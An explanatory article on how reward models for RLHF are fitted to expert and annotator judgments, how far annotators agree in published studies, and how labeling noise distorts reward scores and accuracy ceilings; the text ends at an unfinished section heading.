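# Reward models trained on expert judgments of factuality: why annotators disagree and what it does to the trained policy

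## From an expert's judgment to a trained policy

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how people would judge a piece of text. Developers of language models use one when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, no short program can check whether an answer about a drug is accurate and easy to follow, but a pharmacist can compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

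*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to general requests and introduces InstructGPT. People don't always agree on these comparisons. Even the researchers who designed the summarization task picked the same summary only 73% of the time. A developer can hire professionals to judge answers to medical or legal questions, but they disagree too. The reward model combines their conflicting judgments into one number, and the policy learns from that number alone. How much harm this does depends on why the experts disagreed.

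### What the expert judges

Suppose a patient writes that they have had a cold for four days and asks whether an antibiotic would help. Answer A is that an antibiotic won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, and that the patient should see a doctor if breathing becomes difficult. Answer B is that a short course of antibiotics will clear the cold and stop it from spreading. A physician reads both and picks A.

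The physician picked A mainly for its factuality, meaning that its statements are true of the world. An answer is faithful if a given source text supports its statements. Suppose a clinic asks for a summary of a leaflet that covers only how long colds last. A summary that adds "antibiotics do not work against viruses" is true but unfaithful, because the leaflet does not mention antibiotics. If the leaflet wrongly recommended antibiotics, a summary that repeated the advice would be faithful but false. A text is coherent if, read on its own, it is clear and its parts fit together. "They act on bacteria. No, and rest. It is viral, so it would not" contains no false statement, but a reader cannot tell what "they" and "it" refer to.

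Published results often blur these terms. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries for "accuracy", which they defined as the degree to which the summary's statements are in the original post, so they were measuring faithfulness. Ouyang and colleagues define truthfulness as whether a model's statements about the world are true, but one of their two measures of it was how often the model made up information absent from its input, which is also faithfulness. A gain in "accuracy" may therefore have no bearing on whether a model gets medical facts right. The distinction also affects staffing, because any careful reader who has the source can check faithfulness, while checking factuality takes somebody who knows the subject or has time to look it up.

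An expert is an annotator with professional knowledge of the subject, like the physician above. A trained labeler has instructions, practice and supervision for the labeling task, but lacks that knowledge. A crowdworker takes short paid tasks on an online marketplace, usually with little training. The best-known RLHF studies relied on trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues recruited theirs through a freelancing platform and two labeling services and gave them regular feedback. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a test to screen them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs, but not for expertise in any field. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 US-based annotators from the vendor Scale AI and filtered out prompts containing code because the annotators had no expertise in it.

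### From choices to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) publicly rebuilt OpenAI's summarization pipeline and read that number only at the token that marks the end of the text. (A token is usually a word or piece of a word.) One number therefore has to cover everything about the answer, including its true statements, its false ones, its clarity and its length.

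The usual way to fit the model to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 0.8 gives about 0.69. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

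loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons. Say the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The physician chose A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. Had the physician clicked on B by mistake, the loss would have been 1.17 and the push would have gone the other way, more than twice as hard. The loss contains no term for whether the choice was right.

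Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The constant can vary from question to question, which is why, as Wang and colleagues point out, Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 does not mean that an answer is accurate. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers about the cold had been wrong, the physician would still have had to choose one, and the reward model would have learned to score it higher.

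Disagreement affects the scores at this step. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. If seven physicians in ten prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all ten found the choice hard and leaned slightly towards A, or seven were certain of A and three were certain of B.

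Many teams collect rankings instead of single pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. This is efficient, but the pairs are not independent, so one misplaced answer can make up to eight of them wrong.

Instead of comparing answers, annotators can rate each one by itself, and the network is trained to predict the rating. This is regression, and its usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model had one output for each. A rating has a fixed meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, and separate outputs should keep factuality apart from style. But the correctness and helpfulness ratings were barely distinct, with a correlation of 0.94. Wang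 and colleagues take this as a sign that factuality decides how helpful an answer is once all answers are coherent. It could also mean that annotators who couldn't check the facts based the correctness rating on their general impression of the answer.

Bradley-Terry remains the most popular choice, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), though the same paper notes strong results from regression. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two on the same prompts and answers, using ratings and preferences from the vendor's annotators. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score a better answer above a worse one. Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%, the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch 92.7%, and a combination of the two 94.1%.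 The choice of loss seems to matter little, at least on clean data. The team had already removed the kind of item on which experts disagree. They dropped a tenth of the tasks because the annotators' preferences lay too far apart, and a further 22% of samples because the average preference was about zero.

Ratings and pairwise preferences capture different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

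### From a score to an update

With the reward model finished, the developers freeze it and train the policy against it. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's answers is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the policy is now 55 times as likely as the starting model to produce answer A. If the answer is sixty tokens long, each token is on average only about 7% more likely than before. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.2, which reduces a score of 1.2 to a reward of 1.0.

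According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters more here because the physicians judged a particular collection of answers, and the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues describe the penalty as a guard against over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall.

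Developers have usually trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. Each round of training has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. One of the prompts is the question about the cold, and the policy happens to write answer A.
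2. **Score.** The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. Answer A ends up with 1.0.
3. **Estimate the advantage.** A further network, the value network, predicts how much reward the policy can expect. If it predicted 0.3, then answer A did better than expected by 0.7. This surplus is the advantage. Real implementations compute one for every token.
4. **Make a clipped update.** The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, in small steps.

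The clipping works through the ratio between a token's new probability and the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. For each token PPO maximizes

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where clip holds the ratio between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token in answer A that had a probability of 0.30. Its advantage is positive, so the update pushes it up, but beyond 0.36 the objective goes flat and there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage the flat part would begin below 0.24. The minimum makes the brake one-sided: if a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the unclipped term applies and the update can still correct it. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run 1. With ε at 0.2 the average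 was 0.82. Without any clipping or penalty it was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers. The limit resets with each batch, so the policy can still move far from the starting model over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty restrains this drift by penalizing the policy's total distance from the starting model.

No physician reads the policy's answers during PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. If the reward model scores a false answer higher than the value network predicted, the update makes that answer more likely, just as it would a true one. Reward model errors matter mainly when they rank answers to the same question in the wrong order. An error that raises the score of every answer to a question equally does little damage, because the value network's prediction rises too.

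*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the policy write several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it needs no value network. GRPO is now common for the same job, especially in training models to reason, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes using it with a reward model.

### Measuring how far experts agree

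Before training starts, a developer will want to know how consistent the judgments are. The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, which is how often two annotators give the same judgment of the same item. It is easy to misread, because two people who mostly say "accurate" will often agree even if they never look at the answers.

Take two experts who each judge the same 100 answers. Each calls 80 of them accurate, and they agree on 80 of the 100.

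| | Expert 2: accurate | Expert 2: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: accurate | 70 | 10 |
| Expert 1: inaccurate | 10 | 10 |

If the two had handed out their verdicts at random, at the same rates, both would have said "accurate" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and "inaccurate" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is thus 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the experts actually filled:

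kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

On this scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' 80% agreement is rather modest. The table shows that Expert 2 objected to only half of the 20 answers that Expert 1 called inaccurate, and inaccurate answers are the ones a factuality project most needs to catch. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If each expert had called half the answers accurate, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from datasets with different shares of bad answers are therefore not directly comparable.

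Plain kappa is too strict for ratings on a scale because it penalizes a 3 against a 4 as much as a 0 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Wang and colleagues used this version for HelpSteer2.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) approaches ratings from another side. It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

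ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + rater variance + residual variance).

Rater variance arises because some experts are consistently stricter than others, and residual variance is whatever remains. (One common version leaves out the rater term, on the grounds that a uniformly strict expert still ranks the answers correctly.) With variances of 1.0 for answers, 0.2 for raters and 0.8 for the residual, the ICC is 0.5. If three experts rate each answer and the developer takes the mean, the rater and residual variances shrink to a third and the ICC of the mean rises to 0.75. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the answers being rated. When they are all about equally good, even careful experts get a low ICC because there is little real difference to detect.

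Averaging the experts' ratings reduces error only if their errors are independent. If all three learned the same outdated guideline, their ratings may agree almost perfectly and still be wrong, and neither kappa nor the ICC would show it.

Researchers differ over which problem with expert judgments matters most. Some think expert disagreement is mostly random error, such as slips and lapses of attention, which cancels out with enough labels. Others think experts disagree because they read the question differently, apply different standards or lack a fact about the patient, so averaging their judgments discards information. A third group thinks the most damaging mistakes are those that most experts make in the same direction, because the reward model learns them as correct and then rewards the policy for repeating them.

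## How expert judgments are collected and how far they agree

A physician can judge the two answers to the patient with a cold by picking the better one, scoring each for accuracy, highlighting the words in answer B that are wrong, or checking both against a list of requirements. The task affects how much two physicians disagree and what their disagreement means. If they pick different answers, they may agree on all the facts and differ only over how much to value the advice about seeing a doctor. If one highlights "will clear the cold" as false and the other doesn't, one of them has probably made a mistake.

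### Comparing two answers

OpenAI's 2020 summarization study is an early and well-documented example of collecting comparisons. Trained labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts that the general public can understand, so they didn't need professional knowledge. In earlier work of this kind, labelers had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues set out to bring the labelers' judgments into line with their own.

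The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through a paid training round on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the project, the researchers held office hours, ran a chat room for hard cases, and dismissed the weakest performers.

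The labeler first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This order exposes ambiguities, because someone who already knows the post can fill a summary's gaps without noticing. Then, with the post available, the labeler compared the summaries and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of weight (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) but gave no firm rule for trading one off against another, so two labelers could judge all six alike and still choose different summaries.

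The team measured agreement only by which summary each person chose, excluding comparisons where either person was indifferent. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. This doesn't show that labelers are better judges than researchers, because the margins overlap and the labelers were hired and kept on partly for agreeing with the researchers.

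Agreement depended heavily on the difficulty of the pair. It was about 65% when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same PPO-trained policy, and about 85% when the most proficient labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one. This complicates collecting comparisons throughout training, because people find pairs from a single well-trained policy the hardest to tell apart.

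The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% in cases they discussed with each other, which suggests that not all of their differences were matters of taste. But people also give way to each other in discussion, and judgments made afterward are not independent, so the 95% does not measure reliability the way the 73% does.

Later projects have varied the scale. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators six options, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better". They left out a tie so that annotators would look harder at small differences, but annotators could mark both answers invalid. Annotators preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favored the answer they read last.

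### Rating each answer separately

Stiennon's team also had labelers rate individual summaries on 7-point scales, and described in words what some of the scores meant.

| Score | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong, made up, or the opposite of the post | Impossible to understand |
| 4 | At least one substantial statement that the post lacks or contradicts | Mistakes or confusing wording make it a bit hard to understand |
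| 5 | Any such statement, however small | No description |
| 7 | Nothing incorrect or misleading | Perfectly clear |

A single unsupported statement therefore capped accuracy at 5. Adding the true remark about antibiotics to a summary of a leaflet that never mentions them would have lowered the summary's score by at least two points. This rule prevents some disagreements, because labelers who differ over whether a tiny unsupported detail matters must both give at most a 5, although they can still disagree over whether it is substantial enough for a 4.

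HelpSteer2 collected its ratings from a vendor's annotators, not domain experts. Its screening largely followed that of its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), in which annotators took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. For HelpSteer2, each annotator rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helps keep the scores consistent. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.

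Wang and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages.

| Rating | First collection | After changes to the process | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Annotators agreed much less on coherence than on correctness. This was partly because the definition was vague, and the guidelines had to be clarified on whether coherence covered earlier turns of the conversation. The mix of answers probably also lowered kappa. In the final dataset, coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4 and were only about half as spread out as correctness ratings. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people cannot recognize an incoherent answer.

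The improvement from left to right also has two sources. Clearer guidelines should have made people agree more, but the team also filtered the ratings. It kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five, which would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, then dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed too much. This filtering removed about half of all annotations.

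HelpSteer2-Preference illustrates how much selection alone can raise measured agreement. The raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar preferences for each task and removing tasks where they were still widely spread raised it to 0.843, and removing tasks with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. The annotators did not revise their judgments between these measurements. For a developer estimating how far two annotators will agree on a new answer, 0.472 is a better guide than 0.793.

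*Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (Lai and Tetreault, 2018) reports coherence ratings from two groups who scored the same texts from 1 to 3. One group was 13 raters with experience of linguistic annotation, and the other was 62 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The study used 1,200 texts each from Yahoo forum posts, emails from Hillary Clinton's office, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews. The experienced raters' expertise was in language, not in the subjects of the texts. They received feedback during a calibration phase but no detailed rubric, because the researchers wanted them to use their own judgment.

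The experienced raters agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did on every source. On the forum posts, their weighted kappa was 0.386, against 0.060 for the crowdworkers. The gap was smallest on the Clinton emails, where the kappas were 0.250 and 0.156. The experienced raters agreed least on the Yelp reviews, at 0.181. Their agreement was still only fair, even though these texts varied far more in coherence than a modern model's answers do. The instructions may have contributed, because a text counted as less coherent if it contained unnecessary details, and people can easily differ over which details are necessary.

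Lai and Tetreault combined each group's ratings and found that the crowdworkers' combined rating was "medium" for roughly 40% of texts, about twice the experienced raters' rate. They suggest that the crowdworkers were less sure of themselves and chose the safe option. Averaging could produce the same pattern, because the mean of five conflicting ratings tends to be near the middle.

### Marking the errors

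A correctness score of 2 does not show which statement was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the wrong statements. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, consists of ambiguous factual questions, Wikipedia passages containing the relevant information, and answers written by a language model. The team chose 15 crowdworkers as annotators after reviewing about 70 attempts at a five-question test.

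Workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the remaining text, they highlighted facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also judged whether the answer left out information in the passages, and rewrote the answer to fix its faults. The work took about six minutes per question. Because workers checked answers against the passages, the "factual" errors they marked are failures of faithfulness in the sense used above.

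Workers can find the same mistake but highlight different text. For example, one question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, and part of a model's answer was that Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926. Meighen actually left office in 1921 and returned for a few months in 1926. One worker might highlight the whole sentence, another "from 1920 to 1926", and another just "1926".

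Wu's team had two workers annotate each of 300 examples and found exactly this kind of mismatch. Agreement on the exact boundaries of the errors was low. Agreement was much better on coarser questions:

- whether a sentence contained an incorrect or unverifiable fact: 92%
- whether a sub-sentence (a piece between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent: 83%
- whether the answer was complete: 85%

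The team therefore trained its reward models on these larger units and ignored the exact highlights.

After correcting for chance, workers seem to have agreed slightly less on completeness than on irrelevance, although their raw agreement on completeness was slightly higher. They judged about three quarters of the answers incomplete. Two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60. Irrelevance and similar errors occurred in nearly half the sub-sentences used for training, which puts chance agreement at about 50% and kappa at about 0.66. About a third of the training sentences contained a factual error, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.8 for that category. The true value is probably lower, because the training data left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. Those sentences count as free of factual errors,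 so including them would raise chance agreement.

Even so, this is strong agreement for people with no professional knowledge, who had the evidence in front of them and a narrow question to answer. Wu and colleagues report that the same workers agreed less when comparing whole answers in pairs than on any of the three questions above, and attribute this to vaguer definitions. Only about 1% of the marked errors concerned coherence, so the dataset offers little evidence about it.

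### Grading against a rubric

A rubric specifies in advance what the annotator should look for. The annotator reads one criterion, such as "the answer tells the user when to seek emergency care", and marks it as met or not met.

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria. To find out how consistently physicians apply criteria, OpenAI also had physicians grade responses against 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 grades, which 186 physicians gave across 29,511 cases. Each case is one response paired with one criterion, and typically two physicians graded it.

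The benchmark's developers put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians split in 22.5% of cases and were unanimous in the other 77.5%. The two figures must come from different calculations, because an overall rate cannot lie above the whole range it summarizes. Much of the 77.5% agreement could also arise by chance. Physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people grading at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.37. Splits were most common on criteria about asking the user for missing context (30%) and least common on those about hedging (19%). Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the variation to individual cases and only a small part to some physicians being stricter than others.

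*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of two cohorts of physicians. The benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria, most of them specific to that case or to a few similar ones. One cohort had 90 physicians, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Both cohorts graded 11 language models' answers to the same 250 cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions, each pair on the same criterion for the same answer.

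The team measured agreement with macro-F1. They treated one cohort's grades as predictions of the other's and scored from 0 to 1 how well those predictions recovered the "met" decisions. They then did the same for "not met" and averaged the two scores, which gives both verdicts equal weight even when one is rarer. The average over the 11 models was 0.772. Agreement was 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5.

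The low averages came from a minority of cases on which the cohorts disagreed sharply. About 28% of the Kimi K2.5 cases scored below 0.6, against 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Many of the contested answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or the limits on a drug's use. One physician credits the answer for implying the point, while another wants it stated explicitly. The comparison between models is imperfect because the same physicians did not always grade each model's answers.

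Good agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion also doesn't show that physicians agree on what belongs in the rubric. Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading hospitals write their own answers to 285 cases, and an independent group graded those answers. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. Brevity may explain some of this, since a physician writing by hand will include less than a model. But two physicians who agree that an answer omits a follow-up plan might still disagree on whether it needed one. Whoever writes the rubric decides that question, and the people who later grade answers have no say in it. Writing a rubric is also slow. Each ClinConsensus case took a physician 8 to 16 hours, plus 2 to 4 hours of review.

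### Experts comparing research reports

Pairwise comparison has also been applied to much longer texts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between long reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree and had three of them judge each of 5,651 pairs. The team calls these judges experts but rotated them across topics, so someone judging a legal report may not have known any law.

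Three judges compared each pair of reports and chose the one they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. Any two judges agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three made the same choice on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. By topic, it ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how far claims in each field can be verified. With chance agreement at 50%, those two values correspond to about 67% and 75% agreement, which is a modest gap.

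We can learn little from these figures about how far experts agree on factuality. Before the experts saw the reports, human reviewers and a language model had removed those with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question. The team wanted to learn fine distinctions, so it chose pairs of good reports that were hard to separate. The experts might have agreed far more often if one report in each pair had contained an obvious falsehood.

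### Reading the figures side by side

| Source | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers against researchers | Better of two summaries | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Vendor's annotators | Correctness, 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.472 at first, 0.793 in final data |
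| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Vendor's annotators | Coherence, 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.169 at first, 0.428 in final data |
| Lai and Tetreault | Experienced linguistic annotators | Coherence, 1 to 3 | Weighted kappa 0.181 to 0.386 |
| Lai and Tetreault | Crowdworkers | Coherence, 1 to 3 | Weighted kappa 0.060 to 0.156 |
| Wu and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | Whether a sentence has a factual error, given passages | 92% |
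| Borgohain and Mariathas, on HealthBench | Physicians | Whether a response meets a criterion | 55% to 75% as published; 77.5% of cases unanimous |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two cohorts of physicians | Whether a response meets a criterion | Macro-F1 0.706 to 0.837 |
| Lv and colleagues | Holders of master's degrees | Better of two research reports | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |

The table's agreement figures are different statistics, which is enough to rule out ranking the studies by them, so the crowdworkers' 92% doesn't show that they agreed most. For example, physicians in HealthBench and ClinConsensus agreed at about the same raw rate, since macro-F1 is close to raw agreement when "met" and "not met" are about equally common, as they were in ClinConsensus. But chance agreement was lower in ClinConsensus, at about 50%, so its macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, well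 above HealthBench's 0.37.

The items that annotators judged differ across studies even more than the agreement statistics do. Wu's crowdworkers checked short answers against passages they were given, while a physician grading a response about chest pain has to recall the evidence or look it up. The research reports had already been filtered for factual errors, and HelpSteer2's final figures cover only the ratings left after filtering for disagreement. Even within Stiennon's study, agreement ranged from 65% to 85% depending on the pair being compared and the labeler.

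The table therefore cannot show whether domain experts agree more than other annotators about factuality. That would require a study in which both groups judge the same answers in the same format. Only Lai and Tetreault come close, but they compared judgments of coherence. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effect of experience from that of training, because the crowdworkers saw fewer examples and had no calibration phase.

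### How agreement limits measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the answer that people picked. When people disagree, no model can match all of them, so the rate at which they agree is often treated as an upper limit on the model's score. Lv's team applies this argument to their best system, which matched the experts' majority choice on 65.68% of unseen pairs. They call the experts' own agreement rate of 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs rather than from the model.

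There is a limit, but it usually lies higher than 71.4%. Suppose a share p of all suitable experts would prefer report A. Two experts drawn at random make the same choice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If a fraction p of experts prefers one of two options, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly drawn expert with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When p is 0.8, two experts agree 68% of the time, while the model matches an expert 80% of the time. The model does better because a second expert sometimes picks the minority's choice.

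Over a whole set of pairs, if G is the average rate at which two experts agree, the best possible accuracy against a single expert's choices lies between

G and (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2.

The lower limit applies if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. The upper limit applies if every pair is equally hard. With G at 0.714, the range is 71% to 83%. Lv's team scored its model against the majority of three votes, which raises the upper limit to about 92% because a majority is less erratic than a single vote. Their model might therefore be between 6 and 26 points short of what is possible.

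For a choice between two options with three votes per pair, the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the pairwise agreement, so it adds no information. Telling a coin toss from a moderately hard choice takes at least four votes per pair. These calculations assume that the experts vote independently and that the model doesn't know who is voting.

In ClinConsensus, a model agreed with physicians more closely than they agreed with each other, passing the supposed ceiling on its performance. Zheng's team trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' grades of answers by 12 models and tested it on answers by 11 others. Its macro-F1 was 0.844 against one cohort of physicians and 0.808 against the other, while the two cohorts scored 0.772 against each other. The model already averaged 0.777 before this training. Matching the agreement between two physicians is thus a fairly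 low bar, and a model that does so may still have room to improve.

A reward model's accuracy means little without the human figure for the same items. In the older summarization work, Stiennon's larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on news summaries, a kind of text it had not seen in training, and labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the formula above, the limit on a reward model's agreement with labelers could be anywhere from 67% to 79%. In another test, labelers made small edits that improved a summary, and the same reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people.

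The ceiling also applies to agreement with people, which is different from reward-model error. Suppose seven in ten physicians hold an outdated belief about a drug. A reward model that scores the correct answer higher will match a randomly chosen physician 30% of the time, while one that has learned the outdated belief will match 70% of the time. The second model would score higher on agreement, even though it would train the policy to repeat the mistake.

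## The view that disagreement is random error

On the view that disagreement is random error, most conflicts between experts come from slips. For example, a physician who knows that antibiotics do nothing against viruses might still pick answer B about the cold because they misread it on their ninetieth comparison of the day. On this view, one answer is better, each expert sees which one through some noise, and the experts' errors are independent. More labels, or a better way of weighting them, should then recover the judgment that careful experts would give.

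### What slips do to the reward model

Let P be the probability that a careful expert prefers answer A, and suppose slips reverse a share e of all choices, whichever answer the expert meant to pick. The data then show a preference for A when a careful expert prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P.

With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. The reward model still scores A higher, and it would for any e below one half, because the observed rate is then above 0.5 exactly when P is. But the margin between the two scores, which is log(P / (1 − P)) in the Bradley-Terry model, shrinks from 2.20 at a rate of 0.9 to 1.05 at 0.74.

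Large margins shrink more than small ones, so the developer can't correct the shrinkage just by lowering β, which would largely work if every margin shrank by the same factor. With 20% slips, the observed rate can't rise above 0.8, so no margin can exceed 1.39, however obvious the choice. The Bradley-Terry model requires margins to add up, so if A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A should beat C by about 4.4. After the slips, the observed rates imply margins of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no three scores fit all of them. Training produces a compromise, which is 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64 if each pair gets equally many comparisons.

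This compromise preserves the order of the answers, but the order can come out wrong when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Take four answers with true scores of 3, 0.5, −0.5 and −3. Annotators compare the first with the second, the first with the fourth, and the third with the fourth. With 20% slips, the observed margins are 1.12, 1.38 and 1.12. The second answer then scores 1.12 below the first, and the third scores only 0.25 below it. The third outscores the second, although its true score is one point lower and annotators still favor the better answer in each comparison. A real reward model also learns from comparisons on other questions, which may soften the effect.

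A developer who knows the slip rate e can correct the distortion by training the reward model to predict e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r_A − r_B) instead of the plain sigmoid. This doesn't recover the information lost to slips, so when two answers are close in quality, reaching the same precision as with error-free labels takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many when e is 20%.

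That price may be quite low. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed K. In their simplified model the gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The same ceiling holds for error-free labels and for labels with independent Bradley-Terry noise. With enough comparisons a policy can get within a constant factor of it by simple averaging: annotators compare every pair in a set of answers once, and each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the errors cancel.

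Because M appears inside a logarithm, wasted labels lower the ceiling only slightly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, throwing away two thirds of them lowers it by about 4%. The team also tested the law with a large reward model in place of the annotators, and the law fitted well with and without noise. No human labeled anything in these experiments, and the noise was independent by design.

### Combining several labels

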